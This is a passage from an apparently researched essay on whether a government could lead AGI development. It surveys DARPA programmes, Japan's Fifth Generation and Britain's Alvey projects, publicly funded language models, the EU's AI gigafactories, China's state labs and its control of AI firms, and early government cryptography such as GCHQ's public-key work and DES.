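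Better management probably could not have saved the Strategic Computing programme, since no one in the 1980s knew how to make a computer reason about problems in general or understand a scene. Roland and Shiman contrast the programme with Apollo, whose managers already had the parts of a moon rocket or knew they could get them. The parts of machine intelligence still had to be invented, and no one could predict when that would happen.

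Strategic Computing is the closest the United States has come to a government-led project for something like AGI. DARPA decided when the work started and stopped, and the armed forces were to receive the three main products. The program's failure is good evidence that a research agency cannot produce general intelligence on demand while the main ideas are missing. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if a government took over a leading company's project in 2026, because the government would start with models that already reason, write software and interpret images.

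The programme also ran into trouble over favouring particular companies. The first Bush administration removed DARPA's director, Craig Fields, in 1990 after he used agency money to support an American company that was courting Japanese investors, which critics saw as government interference in the market. In 1993 Stephen Squires, who had led the work on parallel computers, lost his post after complaints that DARPA favoured Intel and a start-up called Thinking Machines. The two companies held about two-thirds of the market for massively parallel computers, and Thinking Machines went bankrupt a year later. A government that chose one AI laboratory as its partner could expect similar complaints from the others.

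The programme's best-known justification is DART, a planning tool built by BBN and other contractors that helped the US military schedule the movement of troops and supplies in the Gulf War of 1990–91. DART reportedly repaid everything DARPA had ever invested in AI. The National Research Council traces this claim to a 1994 report by an association of AI researchers, which paraphrased a former director of the agency. Roland and Shiman repeat a weaker version, in which DART repaid only the AI spending within Strategic Computing. Neither book gives a calculation. DART was evidently useful, but the claim about repayment is weak evidence because it comes from people with an interest in more funding.

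Roland and Shiman nevertheless judge that Strategic Computing probably spent its money as effectively as any government research programme. In their view, it was a fund for many lines of research, though DARPA had sold it to Congress as something much grander.

### Driverless races and the assistant that became Siri

DARPA returned to self-driving vehicles by offering prizes. Congress had set a goal of making a third of the Army's ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. In March 2004, the agency offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle could drive itself fastest across 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. Fifteen vehicles started, and the best, from Carnegie Mellon, got stuck after a little over seven miles.

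DARPA doubled the prize and tried again in October 2005. This time five vehicles completed a 132-mile course, and Stanford's car Stanley won in just under seven hours. In November 2007 the agency moved the race to the streets of a closed air base, where the cars had to obey traffic rules and deal with other vehicles. Six finished, and Carnegie Mellon won the $2 million first prize.

A prize suits an agency that cannot tell which approach will work, because the agency pays only for results and the teams find most of their own money. A prize also brings rivals together. In 2009 Google started a self-driving car project under Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team, and it hired several people from Carnegie Mellon too. The project became the company Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in Phoenix in 2020. That was 16 years after the failed desert race, and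 Google's owner paid for most of the work in between.

CALO, which began in 2003, was a more conventional programme. DARPA paid SRI to lead hundreds of researchers from universities and companies in building an office assistant that would learn from its user how to do tasks such as organizing meetings and sorting email. It is usually estimated to have cost about $150 million. In 2007 SRI set up a separate company, Siri, to develop a simpler assistant for the public. Apple bought the company in 2010 and built Siri into the iPhone the following year. Siri initially used speech recognition from Nuance, another company that had grown out of SRI. CALO's other ideas had less commercial success.

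### When the companies supplied the AI

By the time of the AI Cyber Challenge (2023 to 2025), DARPA was no longer paying for the most important part of the technology. Teams had to build systems that would find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. DARPA (2024) put the total prize money at $29.5 million.

*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes how the contest worked. Its writers include members of the winning team, but they also had the organizers' records and the other finalists' code. Seven of the 42 teams that entered reached the final, where their systems ran without human help for about 143 hours in August 2025. A repair earned three to six points, while proof of a flaw earned only one or two, because a repair saves developers more work. Late answers lost up to half their value, and systems that made many mistakes lost more.

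For the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the organizers hid 63 flaws in the software. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams together found 54 of them (86 percent) and repaired 43 (68 percent). They also found 18 flaws that the organizers had not planted. In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37 percent of the planted flaws and repaired 25 percent.

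A change in the rules may explain part of the improvement. In the semifinal, a system had to prove that a flaw existed before it got credit for a repair, which held back systems that were good at repairing flaws but poor at finding them. In the final, the organizers checked each repair against the proofs from every team. The teams also had another year to work and better language models.

Those models came from private companies. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits for the final. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that the teams spent a total of $359,000 on computing during the final, of which $82,000 went to language models. The top three teams won $8.5 million, about a hundred times what the models cost to run. The teams could use the models cheaply because the companies had already paid to train them. The finalists agreed to release their systems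 as open-source software, and DARPA and its partner agency for health research added $1.4 million in prizes for putting those systems to use.

### Deep learning before and after 2012

DARPA supported neural networks, the technique behind today's AI, but it was not the main funder of the work that made them succeed. Strategic Computing helped pay for ALVINN, a Carnegie Mellon network that learned to steer a van in the late 1980s by watching a person drive. Between 2004 and 2008, a DARPA programme on off-road robots supported Yann LeCun's group at New York University. In 2009, three years before most of the computing industry noticed the field, the agency opened a programme called Deep Learning, which funded Andrew Ng's group at Stanford, among others.

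The breakthrough came in Canada in 2012, when Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network trained on two Nvidia gaming chips. Hinton had moved to Canada from Carnegie Mellon in 1987, partly because he was reluctant to take money from the US military, and relied mostly on Canadian public funding. Google bought the three researchers' new company in 2013. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design that nearly all large language models use. Public money had therefore sustained neural-network research until it worked, but much of that money came from Canada, a smaller country with no plan to build AGI.

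In 2018 DARPA announced a campaign to spend more than $2 billion on AI over several years, about twice what Strategic Computing cost, without adjusting for inflation. Its more recent programmes have narrower goals than building machine intelligence. One combines neural networks with formal reasoning so that people can trust the results, another looks for mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can do, and a third has teams attack battlefield AI to find its weaknesses. A fourth, expMath, which began in 2025 and continues in 2026, aims to speed up mathematics with AI, and none of the four is meant to train a frontier model.

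### Studies that go beyond success stories

The National Research Council found that the federal government supplied the vast majority of university research funds in computing and a substantial share of the funds for all American computing research. It also found that public money financed most of the country's early digital computers. Public and private funding usually complemented each other, as they did in speech recognition. The study provides strong evidence of who paid, but weaker evidence of what would have happened without the money, because it follows cases that received it. Its AI chapter also relies mainly on published accounts and interviews and makes little use of the agencies' own archives.

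A better test would compare people who received money from such an agency with similar people who did not. Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues (2020) came close to this in *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E*, a study of an energy agency that Congress modelled on DARPA. In a set of 1,287 companies, they compared the 25 start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 with rejected applicants and with other clean-energy start-ups. These rejected applicants were among the better of those turned down, because ARPA-E had publicly encouraged them.

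After the award, the funded companies filed successful patent applications at about twice the rate of similar companies. In the comparison with closely matched companies, the likely range was 1.5 to 3.2 times. Rejected applicants patented no more than other start-ups, so the advantage did not arise simply because inventive companies were more likely to apply.

The business results were much weaker. The funded companies did better than the rejected applicants at raising money, surviving, and being acquired or going public, but they did no better than other clean-energy start-ups on any of these measures. With only 25 funded companies, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Its results are consistent with the funded companies raising anywhere from 30 percent less venture capital than similar companies to about five times as much.

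Goldstein and colleagues could not tell whether ARPA-E made the companies more inventive or was good at picking inventive companies. Either skill would be useful in a funder. But the companies' advantage in inventing did not lead to an advantage in business, and that finding matters more for AGI. Turning a working idea into a product that people buy took money and skills that the agency did not supply. Energy hardware takes longer to sell than software, so the gap between invention and business success may be smaller in computing.

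### The programmes that nobody lists

People who think a government could build AGI often cite DARPA's successes, such as the internet, Siri and self-driving cars. Judging the agency by these alone is survivorship bias, because it ignores any programmes that failed. If an agency backs 20 programmes and 17 fail, a list of the three successes doesn't show that most of the programmes failed. Working out the success rate also requires knowing how many programmes the agency backed.

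Roland and Shiman report that DARPA's directors never mention Strategic Computing when they describe the agency's achievements to Congress. They guess that perhaps 85 percent of DARPA's attempts fail. A high failure rate would be acceptable for an agency whose job is to take risks, but it would mean that the next ambitious programme is much more likely to fail than one would expect from the famous ones.

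Success is also hard to judge. Strategic Computing missed its stated goal, but some of its speech research ended up in products. The 2004 desert race had no winner, but it helped start an industry. If enough time passes, a generous judge can call almost any programme a success and credit DARPA with products that also needed years of private work.

It is also easy to judge the US government too harshly from famous failures such as HealthCare.gov, because the systems that worked got little attention. Few people who compare companies with the state remember private failures such as the AI hardware makers that collapsed in the late 1980s. A fair comparison would need a list of every attempt on both sides, and nobody has one for ambitious computing research.

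### Public money first, private builders last

The order of events in these cases is easier to judge than the success rate. DARPA paid early, when no company could expect a return, and private companies later built the product that most people used. The gap between the funding and the product was about a quarter of a century for dictation software, 16 years for driverless taxis and eight for Siri. Private companies eventually took over the internet too, although the government built and ran the first version itself.

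AI as a whole has followed the same path. DARPA funded much of American AI research from the 1960s to the 1990s, and companies now pay to train the leading models. These models have many paying customers and investors willing to fund the next version, so they no longer fit the conditions that Azoulay and colleagues set out for an agency like DARPA. If AGI grows out of today's models, then judging by DARPA's record, a company will build it using ideas that governments helped pay for decades earlier.

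The prediction that a company will be first would be weaker if today's methods stopped improving and AGI needed an idea that no company wanted to finance. A research agency might then matter again, as it did in 1962. Even so, in most of these cases DARPA's contractors and students took the idea to a company once it began to work, and a government that wanted to be first would have to prevent that.

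## State programmes to build AI in Japan, Europe, the Gulf and China

The Japanese project that helped DARPA get the money for Strategic Computing was a state attempt to build an intelligent machine. Britain responded with its own programme, and since 2021 public bodies in China, France, Switzerland and the Gulf have paid for large language models. These cases are closer to a public AGI project than most of DARPA's grants were, because a government or public institute set out to get a working AI system. None produced the best system in the world, though Abu Dhabi came fairly close in 2023.

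### Japan's bet on logic

In 1982, after three years of study, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project. The ministry wanted computers that could draw conclusions from stored knowledge and talk with people in ordinary language. It also hoped to refute the charge that Japan only exploited foreign inventions. A new institute in Tokyo led the research with engineers on loan from the big Japanese computer makers, which also built the hardware. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion ($417 million) and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

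The planners bet on logic programming. In most programming languages, a programmer writes the steps the computer should follow. In a logic language such as Prolog, the programmer writes facts and rules, and the computer looks for a proof. Given the facts that Aiko is Kenji's parent and Kenji is Yumi's parent, and a rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can prove that Aiko is Yumi's grandparent. A harder question may require it to try thousands of combinations of rules. Many of these attempts don't depend on each other, so separate processors can make them at the same time. The project therefore also bet on parallel machines designed to run logic programs.

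The plan called for machines that could make between 100 million and a billion logical inferences per second, when ordinary computers managed perhaps 100,000. By the end the project had five working parallel prototypes, and the fastest reached roughly the lower end of that range, but the machines still could not reason as people do. Tech Monitor reported when the project ended that most of the manufacturers had built only one-off prototypes and put none into production. The project's software went into the public domain, but it was of little value unless somebody paid to convert it for ordinary computers.

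Those ordinary computers had improved much faster than the special ones. A company that sells millions of chips can afford to redesign them constantly, while a maker of a few research machines cannot. If a special machine starts out ten times as fast as an ordinary one, and ordinary chips double in speed every 18 months, the advantage is gone after five years. That is about the time it takes to design and build the next special machine. Makers of AI hardware in the United States failed for much the same reason in the late 1980s.

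Extra speed also helped less than the planners had hoped. If each step of a proof offers three choices, a machine that is a thousand times faster can search only about six steps further in the same time. People still had to write all the knowledge by hand. The methods that later succeeded learn from data, an approach the ministry had not chosen in 1982.

In 1992 the New York Times quoted Kazuhiro Fuchi, who headed the project, as saying that critics who once called it reckless now complained that it had "failed to achieve such grand goals" (story reproduced by San José State University). The project's defenders say the critics misunderstood its purpose. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996) write in *Japan's technology policy* that its main aim was basic research for the international community, and that it was never meant to make Japanese industry more competitive. They date its end to March 1995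 because they include a smaller follow-on project, which moved the software to ordinary computers and so effectively gave up the bet on specialised hardware.

That defence explains the lack of sales, but not the failure to produce intelligent machines. The computer scientist Philip Treleaven makes a more modest case in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*. He considers the plan the most valuable part, because Japan brought its leading experts together, collected the best information from around the world and agreed on a direction. But experts can agree on the wrong direction, and this consensus committed a national project to a single approach for ten years.

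### Britain's answer

In October 1981 a British delegation of officials, academics and business people went to Tokyo to discuss working together. Britain decided to set up its own programme instead, named after John Alvey of British Telecom, who led the committee that proposed it. The Alvey Programme ran from 1984 to 1990 on a budget of about £350 million, with roughly £200 million from the government and the rest from industry. It covered chip-making, software engineering, the design of easy-to-use computers, and "intelligent knowledge-based systems", a British name for much of AI.

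The government funded joint projects between companies and universities rather than trying to build one machine. It usually paid half of a company's costs. According to Treleaven, European companies and universities had very little contact before Japan's Fifth Generation project, even within a single country, and its example changed how governments organized such research.

An official evaluation in 1991 found that Alvey had met many of its technical aims and built lasting links between firms and universities, but had not made the British computer industry noticeably more competitive. In 1990, the year the programme ended, Fujitsu of Japan bought 80 percent of ICL, Britain's main computer maker and a leading participant in Alvey. Spreading the money protected Britain from a failure as conspicuous as Japan's, but it also left nobody responsible for combining the results into a complete system,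 a weakness Alvey shared with Strategic Computing.

### Language models paid for with public money

Governments now have an easier technical task than Japan had in 1982, because companies have already shown that large language models work and have published much of the method. A state can copy that method, and its results then depend on how much computing it can afford, the quality of its data and the skill of its team.

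A common rule of thumb for the computing needed to train such a model is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *C* is the number of arithmetic operations, *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) that each piece of text passes through, and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. For BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters that its makers trained on 366 billion tokens, this gives about 3.9 × 10²³ operations.

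| Public model | Training operations | A leading private model of the time | Private model's advantage in computing | Test results, public against private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, France (July 2022) | 3.9 × 10²³ | Google's PaLM, 2.5 × 10²⁴ | About 6 times | Programming problems solved at the first attempt: 16% against 26% |
| Falcon 180B, Abu Dhabi (September 2023) | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | OpenAI's GPT-4, about 2 × 10²⁵ | About 5 times | General knowledge (MMLU): about 70% against 86% |
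| Apertus 70B, Switzerland (September 2025) | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | xAI's Grok 4, about 5 × 10²⁶ | About 75 times | Graduate-level science (GPQA): 31% against about 88%, the latter on a harder subset |

The figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are outside estimates and could be far off. The developers also did not all run the tests in the same way. Even so, the gap in computing clearly widened after 2023.

The language model BLOOM came from BigScience, an open collaboration centred on the company Hugging Face and French researchers in natural language processing. More than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered to take part. According to *BLOOM* (2022), the French state contributed time on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer, where the model was trained on 384 graphics chips for about three and a half months. In an outside comparison on English-language tasks, BLOOM was about as accurate as the original GPT-3,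 then two years old, and less accurate than newer models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. OpenAI's Codex, a specialist model with 12 billion parameters, solved nearly twice as many programming problems as BLOOM at the first attempt.

BLOOM's team had chosen the model's size before research by Google's DeepMind showed that models of that period were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. The research suggested training on about 20 tokens per parameter, and BLOOM had two. The team added 25 billion tokens when the findings came out, but it could not start again. OpenAI had made the same mistake with GPT-3, but a company with a steady supply of computing power can correct it in the next model, while a collaboration with a single grant may not get a second attempt. France was also only a funder, so BLOOM would not count as government-led under the two-part standard.

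Abu Dhabi's Falcon models fit the standard much better. The government's Technology Innovation Institute decided to build them, employed the researchers and owned the result. It trained Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon. When the institute published its results in 2023, it ranked Falcon 180B among the three best language models in the world, with GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. That was the institute's own judgement, but the model did about as well on general-knowledge questions as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT. A government laboratory with no long history in AI had therefore come within about a year of the leading company.

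Abu Dhabi did not keep up that pace. The Falcon models of 2024 and 2025 had at most 34 billion parameters, and the institute aimed them at users who wanted small, efficient models. Meanwhile MGX, a state-backed investment company, bought a stake in OpenAI, and the emirate's technology group G42 began building a very large data centre for OpenAI to use. Abu Dhabi was rich but did not have many AI researchers, so it may have seen investing in the leading companies as a better use of money than competing with them.

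### Why Apertus scored lower than its size would suggest

Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built the language model Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They trained the larger version, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Apertus*). The main training run took about six million chip-hours on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano. They published the model, the code and the data recipe.

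On MMLU, a widely used exam covering 57 subjects, Apertus scored 69.6 percent. Meta's Llama 3.3, which has the same number of parameters and was trained on about as much text, scored 87.5 percent. The gap was larger on one set of competition mathematics problems, where Apertus scored 31 percent and Llama 60 percent. DeepSeek-V3, which a private Chinese company released nine months before Apertus, took about half as many operations to train and scored about 88 percent on MMLU. A shortage of computing power therefore cannot explain Apertus's low score, although it would prevent Switzerland from training a model on the scale of Grok 4.

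The Apertus team's rules for data explain part of the difference in scores. The team left out every website whose owner had told AI companies not to collect its content, including older copies of those sites. About 40 percent of the training text was in languages other than English. But OLMo 2, a model from an American non-profit institute that also publishes its training data, scored 77.9 percent with fewer than half as many parameters. Apertus scored slightly higher than OLMo 2 on the multilingual version of the exam, so the team's choice of languages had some benefit.

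Another cause, according to Hernández-Cano and colleagues, is that Apertus had not gone through reinforcement learning, as most rival models had. This later stage of training rewards correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and programming. A public team could add it with more time, people and computing.

The Swiss case is more encouraging about engineering. The Alps supercomputer had never run so large a job, and early attempts suffered from slow storage, a faulty chip driver and an operating system error that crashed machines. With their suppliers, the supercomputing centre's engineers fixed or worked around these problems, and they eventually ran 4,096 chips at about 80 percent of the efficiency of a small cluster. A state that already owns a large scientific computer can evidently learn to train a big language model on it, at least when it can buy the chips from Nvidia.

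Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype* reports four million downloads of Apertus and at least 70 outside deployments. The canton of Ticino is adopting the model to translate sensitive documents. An engineer at a company that works with Apertus told Swissinfo that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it launched. Another company had not yet used it for any client.

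In July 2026 the universities released version 1.5 of Apertus, which can understand images and audio, and they plan to release version 2.0 in 2027. In the announcement by the supercomputing centre CSCS (2026), Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said that Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Its scores are therefore better evidence of what a small, law-abiding public project achieves when pursuing its own goals than of what a state could achieve if it wanted to win and would spend whatever it took.

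### The European Union's gigafactories

The EU is spending more on computers than on a model of its own. It has 19 "AI factories", which give researchers and start-ups time on public supercomputers. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven much larger "gigafactories". ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reports that the EU and national governments would provide up to €10 billion. The Commission hopes private investors will add at least €20 billion.

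| | Smaller sites | Larger sites |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum number | 4 | 3 |
| EU money per site, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per site, second phase | Up to €400 million more | Up to €800 million more |
| EU total | €2 billion | €3 billion |

National governments would match the EU's €5 billion, but in the first phase the EU's share is only €1 billion. That may be why Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*, counts only about €1 billion as committed. Stan adds that the chips will still be American. On 26 November 2026, two weeks after bidding closed, Euronews' *L'UE lance l'initiative AI Gigafactories* (2026) said the initiative "could" raise more than €30 billion. Even that would be small compared with the more than $600 billion that large American technology companies planned to spend on data centres in 2026 alone, according to The Decoder's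 *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories*.

The timetable is a bigger obstacle to the EU being first to AGI. The Commission expects to choose the winners by early 2027. Construction would start later that year, and the sites would open within 18 months. If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months held, the length of task the best AI models can handle would grow 32-fold in those 18 months.

The EU would also use the gigafactories mainly to supply computing power, with which companies, universities and public authorities would train their own models. Europe's public model projects are modest. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of about 20 universities, companies and computing centres that began work in 2025, has a budget of €37 million. A preview of EuroLLM-22B, another EU-backed model, scored 65 percent on MMLU in the Apertus team's tests. The Commission has also started a "frontier AI grand challenge",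 which The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules* lists among the Commission's measures to increase the use of AI. The challenge could help a European company train a larger model, but the company would still be the developer.

### China's state laboratories and its companies

The Chinese government said in 2017 that it wanted the country to lead the world in AI by 2030. Several of its public laboratories work towards general AI, but none of them makes China's leading models.

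The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) came closest. It opened in 2018 with support from the science ministry and the city of Beijing, and in June 2021 it presented Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. That ratio overstates the difference in computing, because Wu Dao was a "mixture of experts", a design in which each piece of text passes through only a small part of the model. BAAI reported that the model matched or beat the best systems on nine tests, but few outsiders ever had access to the full version. The academy later moved to smaller open models, tools and evaluation.

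The people who worked on Wu Dao had more influence than the model itself. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua University professor who led the project, also co-founded the company now called Z.ai. In 2023 Yang Zhilin, who had worked on Wu Dao, founded Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. As in the United States, public money paid for early work and companies then built the products.

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence is pursuing AGI by a different route from large language models. Song-Chun Zhu, who returned from the University of California, Los Angeles, to found the institute in 2020, thinks that these models imitate without understanding. He compares them to parrots and wants machines that are more like crows, which can solve an unfamiliar problem after seeing very little. In 2024 the institute showed Tong Tong, a virtual child that sets its own tasks in a simulated home,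 such as wiping up spilled milk. If Zhu is right, the Chinese state has a head start on an approach that most companies have ignored. But the institute has not yet shown a system that can do the long software and research tasks that the leading language models do.

Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen mainly builds public computing facilities. It runs large clusters of Huawei chips and has trained models with companies, including PanGu-α with Huawei and a version of ERNIE with Baidu, both in 2021. It would be a natural place to run a national project that could not use American chips.

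DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which make some of China's best models, are private-sector companies. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and paid for its research with the fund's profits. Alibaba is a large online retailer and cloud provider with shareholders around the world, and Moonshot raised money from investors including Alibaba. The government did not plan DeepSeek's success, and few officials seem to have expected it.

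### How the Chinese government steers private AI companies

The state can help or hinder these companies. Its financial support usually comes as investment and cheap inputs rather than contracts to build particular models. A state-backed AI fund with 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) started in early 2025, cities hand out vouchers for computing time, and some provinces sell cheaper electricity to data centres that use Chinese chips.

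The Chinese government also influences which chips companies buy. Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* quotes President Trump as saying that China had broadly refused to let its companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips because "they want to develop their own". By then Chinese manufacturers had 41 percent of the home market for AI chips, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. Favouring domestic chips can slow AI companies down. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips, and that the company went back to Nvidia for training after persistent technical problems.

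The Communist Party also has a presence inside companies. Chinese law lets party members form a branch in any company and obliges the company to support the branch's activities. State investors have bought 1 percent stakes in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, and the ByteDance stake came with a seat on the subsidiary's board. A 2017 law requires organizations to help the intelligence services when asked, which the state could use to obtain a finished model.

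In 2026 the Chinese government began treating AI researchers as strategic assets. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reports, citing unnamed sources, that some founders, executives and researchers at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek need permission to travel abroad. Officials choose them for their importance to the country, whatever their rank. A Bloomberg report of September 2026, cited in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), says the rule also covers the spouses and children of certain executives. The controls make it harder for American companies to hire these people, but they could also persuade ambitious engineers to leave China earlier in their careers, before the rule applies to them.

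China's government wants to keep AI companies and technology in the country. It ordered the American company Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI agent company that had moved from China to Singapore, and reportedly barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China during the investigation. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, July 2026) reported that officials had discussed limits on foreign use of the best models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The draft rules that followed in October were narrower. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes controls on 23 AI technologies that would restrict running certain models overseas, but not access to them through websites and apps.

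Together these powers give the government far more influence over its AI companies than most Western governments have over theirs. But no known public rule lets the state decide when a company starts or stops a training run, so on the public evidence the companies' models do not meet the two-part standard.

### Is there a hidden Chinese AGI project?

China can run a large technology project in secret. In December 2025 Reuters described a state-coordinated effort in Shenzhen to build a machine for making the most advanced chips. Huawei helped coordinate it, some engineers worked under false names, and people involved compared it to the Manhattan Project. The team had a prototype by early 2025 but had not yet made working chips with it. The government concentrated its secret effort on the part of AI where foreign suppliers could cut China off. This is evidence of its competence and priorities,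 but not of a hidden AGI laboratory.

Some researchers see a deliberate state push towards AGI in China. In *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025), William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University argued that China was using the city of Wuhan to test a different route, in which AI learns by acting in factories, streets and public services. They relied on public plans and the work of known institutes, so if they are right, the programme is not secret. The work of Zhu's institute in Beijing is consistent with their argument.

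China's main AI policies focus more on practical uses than on AGI. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's leaders that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications. The government's "AI Plus" plan, published that August, set a target of more than 90 percent adoption for AI agents and smart devices by 2030, but no date for AGI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge concluded in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence of a Chinese race to superintelligence, and warned that American talk of such a race could help start one.

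China's public plan for useful AI doesn't rule out a secret plan for something else, but a secret project would have to recruit many of the country's best researchers and take a large share of its scarce advanced chips. During the Second World War, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American nuclear scientists had stopped publishing and suspected that they were working on a bomb. China's leading AI researchers haven't stopped publishing. The travel rules apply to people who still work at known companies, and those companies continue to release some of the best open models in the world. This evidence would be much weaker if the government made the companies keep their best work to themselves, because a commercial laboratory under strict export rules would look much like a secret state project from outside.

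China's government and the companies don't look like partners in a single project, either. InternetUA mentions a report that the country's internet regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot on suspicion of passing their users' requests to Anthropic's model Claude. A government that was directing the companies' work day to day should not have needed an investigation to find out, though agencies don't always share what they know.

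A sudden takeover is therefore more plausible than a hidden laboratory. The Chinese government has already identified many of the people it would need and can stop them from leaving, and no legislature would openly contest the funding. The time needed to authorize a takeover, *A* in the earlier inequality, could be only weeks. But China's AI companies have fewer advanced chips than American companies for training their next models, and their best public models are some months behind.

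## Software and cryptography that governments built ahead of industry

The public AI programmes all finished behind private companies, but governments have led in other kinds of computing. Intelligence agencies found new methods of encryption years before universities did, and NASA paid for some of the most reliable programs ever written. These cases show that states can produce good software. Most of them are decades old, though, and in late 2026 two AI companies made discoveries in cryptography, the intelligence agencies' own field.

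### Encryption without a shared secret

Until the 1970s, people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to agree on a secret key. If each of 1,000 military units needs a separate key for every other unit, someone has to deliver 499,500 keys safely.

In January 1970 James Ellis, of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, argued that two people could exchange encrypted messages without sharing a secret. He took the idea from an unknown wartime researcher at Bell Telephone Laboratories. As Schneier (1998) explains in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, the receiver adds noise to the telephone line so that an eavesdropper hears only noise, then subtracts that noise to recover the message. Ellis proved that a digital version could exist but had no practical way to make one.

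Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had joined GCHQ that autumn, found one in November 1973. In the method that Cocks (1973), in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, described, the receiver picks two prime numbers, keeps them secret and sends out only their product, *N*. The sender turns the message into a number *C* and sends back

*D* = *C*^*N* mod *N*,

which is the remainder after dividing *C*^*N* by *N*. Suppose the primes are 5 and 7, so *N* is 35, and the message is 3. The sender raises 3 to the 35th power, divides by 35 and gets a remainder of 12. The receiver raises 12 to the 11th power, divides by 35 and gets 3 again. Anyone who knows the two primes can easily work out that the second power should be 11. Anyone who knows only *N* has to find its factors first. That is trivial for 35, but nobody has published a way for ordinary computers to do it in a reasonable time when the primes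 have hundreds of digits.

A colleague, Malcolm Williamson, described another method in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (1974), then found a simpler one that he wrote up in 1976. That same year, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the general idea and a method much like Williamson's. In 1977 three researchers at MIT announced RSA, which is essentially Cocks's method. GCHQ was about six years ahead on the idea and more than three years ahead on the best-known way of carrying it out.

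GCHQ kept this work secret until December 1997. The dates come from its own documents, but the people with most reason to dispute them have not done so. Diffie accepted that the British had made the discovery in parallel, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, an official American profile, also describes the earlier British work. In 2016 GCHQ's director released two of Ellis's original papers, according to The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography*.

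GCHQ gained little from discovering public-key cryptography first. Schneier argues that the agency found the mathematics but did not see its uses. Soldiers get their keys through the chain of command and rarely need to write to strangers, whereas customers and shops do so all the time. GCHQ also missed digital signatures, which let anyone check who sent a message. The first military device to use public-key cryptography, an American secure telephone, did not appear until the 1980s.

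Secrecy made it harder to find such uses, because a secret discovery reaches fewer people who might think of one. Ellis notes in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that most scientists want to publish first, while cryptography is most valuable when adversaries know little about it.

### The attack that the designers of DES already knew

In 1973 the US government asked for a standard cipher to protect unclassified data. IBM offered one based on its earlier work for bank cash machines. The NSA reviewed the cipher, and in 1977 it became the Data Encryption Standard (DES). It scrambles a message in 16 rounds, using eight tables that replace one group of bits with another. IBM would not explain how it had chosen the tables, and many outsiders suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in them.

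In 1990 two Israeli academics, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, presented differential cryptanalysis, a new way to attack ciphers. An attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then looks at how the coded versions differ. Differences that turn up more often than they would by chance reveal something about the key.

Each DES table turns six bits into four, so two results can differ in 16 possible ways. If an attacker changes the input in one fixed way and tries all 64 inputs, a perfectly even table would produce each difference four times. The designers of DES allowed no difference to appear more than 16 times. The attacker has to follow a difference through many rounds, and the probabilities multiply, so this limit means the attack needs a very large number of messages. Biham and Shamir's published attack on full DES needed about 140 trillion chosen messages. Most randomly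 chosen tables would have been much weaker.

Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained in 1994 that the team had known about the attack by 1974 and had designed the tables to resist it. The NSA also knew about the attack, and after discussions with the agency, IBM kept it secret because it would work against many other countries' ciphers. The agency was therefore at least 16 years ahead of the published literature, and it had used its knowledge to protect a public standard.

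IBM, however, found the attack when it had a commercial reason to build a strong cipher, so the NSA was not 16 years ahead of the company. Part of the lead that outsiders attributed to the NSA was IBM's, and the NSA had persuaded the company to hide it.

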